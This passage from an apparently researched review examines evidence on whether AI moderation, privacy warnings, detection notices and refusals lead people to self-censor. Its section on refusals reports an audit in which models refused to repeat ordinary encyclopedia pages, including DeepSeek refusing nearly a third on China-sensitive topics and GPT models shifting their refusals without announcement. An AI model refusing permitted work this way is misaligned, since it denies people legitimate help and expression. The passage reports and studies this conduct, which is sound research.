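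The main criticism came in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the National Security Agency. Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, presented the fall in views as evidence of a chilling effect. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, responded for the US government that total views had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the revelations. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may explain the peak. Salzberg also objected that the model assumes a single break in June instead of looking for breaks in the data, and that adding up views of 48 articles hides large differences between them. According to Salzberg, Penney replied that counts for individual articles add noise.

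An invented example shows how much the assumed break could matter. Suppose the articles get 100 views a month for 15 months, 130 in April 2013 because of a news event, 115 in May and 100 in every later month. No reader is avoiding the articles, but the late peak makes the line fitted to the earlier months slope upwards, so the model estimates an immediate drop of about 9% in June. April's views would have to more than double to produce a 30% drop in this way. The criticism therefore casts doubt on the size and timing of Penney's effect, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

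Although the study is about government and reading, not AI and speaking, its method would work for studying a forum that started rewriting posts on a known date, especially if a similar forum did not.

### What people report about holding back

*Silence and Noise* relies on self-reports from 390 American social media users, who were surveyed about six topics, including politics, health and religion. For each topic, they gave their private opinion on one issue, such as climate change. They also said whether they would post about it, what they would say publicly, and what share of their connections agreed with them. They were willing to post in at least 1,627 of the 2,340 possible cases, or 70%.

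People were more likely to stay silent if they thought few of their connections agreed with them, as the spiral of silence predicts, or if they rarely posted. Those who were willing to post also tended to tone down their opinions more when they expected less support, though this link was weaker.

The paper also links larger audiences to silence, but only when comparing people who post equally often. People with larger audiences post more, and people who post more are less likely to stay silent on a given topic. The paper estimates this indirect link at −0.18, which nearly cancels the direct link of +0.19, so a platform that showed posts to more people would not necessarily make its users quieter.

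The survey shows that much silence has causes other than AI, though it was not designed to measure AI's effect. When asked why their posts differed from their beliefs, 100 of the 390 people gave reasons related to how others would see them, such as wanting acceptance or avoiding conflict. Only four mentioned features of the platform. One interviewee had noticed that YouTube punishes people for saying certain words, which is closer to what an AI filter might do.

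These reasons may understate the role of software, because people can't report the influence of a filter they have never noticed. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants denied an influence that the researchers could measure. People can also overstate the role of software. A tenant who posts less after the forum introduces its AI may blame the AI when the actual cause is that the neighbours have become ruder.

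In *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) define AI-induced silence as people expressing themselves less when generative AI output enters a team's discussion. They surveyed professionals who had taken part in such discussions. They hypothesize that people hold back more if they fear being judged, if their team already discourages speaking up, or if the AI's output matches their own thinking. They expect these effects to be stronger where AI has become a routine part of work, and they expect silence to go along with less willingness to share knowledge and more apathy about the task.

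How much silence lowers welfare depends on why people stay silent. The team loses little when someone says nothing because the AI has already made their point, but it may lose an idea the AI could not provide when someone holds back a different point for fear that it will look poor beside the AI's fluent answer. A survey that only counted how many people stayed silent would miss this difference.

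Researchers would also struggle to tell from such a survey whether AI caused the silence. A timid person in an unfriendly team would probably say little in meetings with or without AI. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would need to observe similar teams, or the same team, discussing similar problems without it.

### What people do after a post is removed

Researchers can track a person's activity from the date their post is removed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (*Who, Why, and How*, 2026) examined 11.8 million removals on Reddit, involving 9.3 million users, from 2021 to 2025. They compared removals by bots, moderators using personal accounts, and accounts that represent a whole moderation team.

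They gave each user a self-censorship score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))), where x = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1))

The added 1 counts the removed post. A user whose posting falls by 84% scores 0.5, one whose posting halves scores 0.16, and one whose posting does not change scores 0.07.

Users withdrew least after removals by bots. The average score was 0.072 higher after removals by personal accounts and 0.085 higher after removals by team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule rather than judging them. A message from a team account does not identify who sent it, so an appeal may seem hopeless. They observed only behaviour, so these explanations are untested.

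The groups also differed in why their posts were removed. About 55% of removals by bots were for account issues, such as an account being too new, compared with 18% by team accounts and 15% by personal accounts. New users may post more as they settle in, whatever happens to their first post. The three groups ranked in the same order within each type of violation, but the gap between bots and humans was modest for formatting mistakes and larger for harmful or illegal content. Communities that rely on bots may also differ in other ways.

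The scores also reflect a lot of ordinary fluctuation in how much people post. If that fluctuation follows a bell curve with the spread that Zhou and colleagues report, users who had no posts removed would score about 0.12 on average. Users averaged 0.081 after removals for formatting and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. The study is therefore better evidence about which removals people react to most than about whether removal silences them at all.

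The result may not apply to modern AI either. Zhou and colleagues identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, which would include a simple program that checks posts against a list of banned words. A language model that misreads a joke as a threat might seem less impartial than such a program. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that automated screening silences more people than human screening. But it only compares kinds of moderator, and a forum with no moderation might have more speakers than one with either kind, or fewer if abuse drove people away.

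### Imagining an AI privacy warning

An AI can also discourage people from posting by warning them that they could be identified. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, studied a proposed tool that estimates how many people a draft could describe. A draft that fits 11 million people reveals little about its author, while one that fits 20 might let an employer work out who wrote it.

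The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about characters who wanted to post but feared being identified. In one, Emma wants advice about an ex-partner who is harassing her. The last panel was blank, and participants wrote what happened after the character used the tool. Each wrote three stories, making 132 in total. The researchers did not test the tool on real posts.

In 87 stories, the character edited the post to reduce the risk. In 25, or 19%, the character decided not to post, deleted existing posts or left Reddit. This often happened when the tool pointed out a danger without explaining how to reduce it. In one participant's story, Emma deleted her draft and shut her laptop, wondering if she could ever safely ask for advice online.

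The stories suggest a plausible cause of silence that the designers could address, for example by suggesting safer wording. But the 19% is not an estimate of how many real users would go silent. The characters were already afraid, and participants did not write matching stories without the tool, so some of the characters might have given up anyway. People may also invent more dramatic endings than they would choose in life.

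Silence can also be the better outcome. If Emma's ex-partner would have recognised her, a warning that stops her from posting may protect her from serious harm. The warning serves her badly if the estimate is wrong or if she could have posted safely after changing two details. Counting posts would not distinguish between these cases.

Tools that comment on tone might discourage people in a different way, because someone whom an AI repeatedly tells they sound angry might eventually stop writing. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), 58.3% of the participants who received an AI's analysis of the emotions in their own messages appreciated the system or the idea behind it. Some felt that it misread their feelings, and two found it hard to make their language less negative. These reactions don't show whether anyone said less.

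### Can AI help hesitant people speak?

In some of the same stories, an AI gives people the confidence to post. In one, a worker called Mel wants to report wrongdoing at his company but almost stays silent out of fear. The tool helps him remove identifying details, and he goes ahead. In 55 of the 132 stories, characters used the tool to make their posts safer, published them and weren't identified. But the characters wanted to post from the start, so most of these stories don't show that the tool led someone to speak who would otherwise have stayed silent.

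The tool can also give users false confidence. One participant misread an estimate that a post matched only 20 people as a one-in-20 chance of being identified, and imagined the character feeling relieved. In 11 of the stories, someone identified the character, usually after the character had used the tool to edit the post.

The interviews in *Silence and Noise* suggest other ways AI could help. One person said they would be much more likely to post something if a fact-check had confirmed it, and another said they would join in more on Reddit if they were more anonymous. An AI could check a claim before its author posts it, or disguise a recognisable writing style. However, both interviewees were predicting their own behaviour.

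There is little evidence from behaviour. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly in the 680-person discussion experiment, but only among people paid to take part. The petition tool did not clearly bring in more writers. Neither result rules out a benefit for people who face a particular obstacle, such as writing in a second language.

### When the AI refuses

An AI's refusal to produce a text can look like censorship, and researchers can count refusals much more easily than silences. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics, from gun policy to religion. About every two weeks, they gave each page to several models with the instruction "repeat after me". They also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter, which flagged 2.4% of them.

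| Model | Pages refused, all topics | Pages refused, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The overall refusal rates are low, as expected for encyclopedia articles, but DeepSeek refused almost a third of the pages on topics that China censors. The gap between the two OpenAI models is weaker evidence of how they treat social issues, because 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of pages. Length is also a doubtful explanation, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages.

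Refusals also changed without any announcement. In August 2025, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages about abortion, and GPT-4.1 refused more of them soon afterwards. To check whether this was chance, Dai and colleagues resubmitted GPT-4.1's newly refused abortion page 100 times. The model openly refused 88 times and failed to repeat the text properly the other 12. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. The changes coincided with news about the Gaza conflict and a Texas bill on abortion pills, but the researchers could only speculate about the cause.

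A refusal differs from self-censorship because the user has already decided to speak. Like the refusals in Chen and Chen's tests, it silences users only if they then give up, and the audit included no users. A request to recite an encyclopedia is also unusual, and a model might refuse it but still help someone express an opinion on the same topic.

Refusals matter more when people have no other way to be heard. If a forum accepts only posts that its AI has rewritten, a refusal keeps the author out as effectively as a ban. People may also learn to avoid topics that the AI often refuses. Researchers would have to follow users over time to detect this kind of self-censorship.

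### Telling people that an AI will check their text

Researchers could test for self-censorship most directly by telling some people that an AI will rewrite, screen or check their words, telling others nothing, and counting how many in each group choose to speak. A limited search of research preprints found no such experiment. The closest study was *Can Humans Detect AI?*, in which Tabach (2026) asked people to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot's help. One group saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. The final sample had 12 writers who saw the notice and nine who did not.

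The notice did not clearly change how people wrote. Both groups copied heavily from the chatbot. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of one of its messages, the average overlap was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

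Tabach calculates that a result this far from 50% would be very unlikely by chance, but the calculation treats every judgement as independent. The judges all read the same 41 texts by 21 people, so one or two writers with an unusually natural style could have produced the difference. Tabach found no measurable feature of the texts that explained the difference.

The experiment was unlikely to detect people choosing not to write, because Tabach invited people to write and there was no penalty for using AI. More warned than unwarned writers finished, so the results showed no sign that the notice drove people away, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. A student who risks failing a course might react to the same notice by not handing in an essay, or by avoiding a style that a detector could mistake for AI.

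A better experiment would separate the effect of AI from the effect of moderation. Researchers could invite people to comment on a local plan and tell each person, at random, that nobody will screen the comments, that a person will, or that an AI will apply the same rules as a human screener. If 60% commented without screening, 50% with a human screener and 48% with an AI, 10 points of the fall would come from being screened at all and 2 from the screener being an AI. Keeping the audience the same in all groups would hold social pressure fairly constant, and promising never to share names with the authorities would reduce fear of surveillance.

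The experiment would have to be large. If half of people normally comment and an AI notice lowers that to 45%, researchers need about 1,560 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the notice has that effect only on a minority of one in five, the average falls by one percentage point, and they need about 39,000 per group. They could avoid needing such a large sample by asking for people's opinions beforehand and recruiting enough people with unusual views to study them separately.
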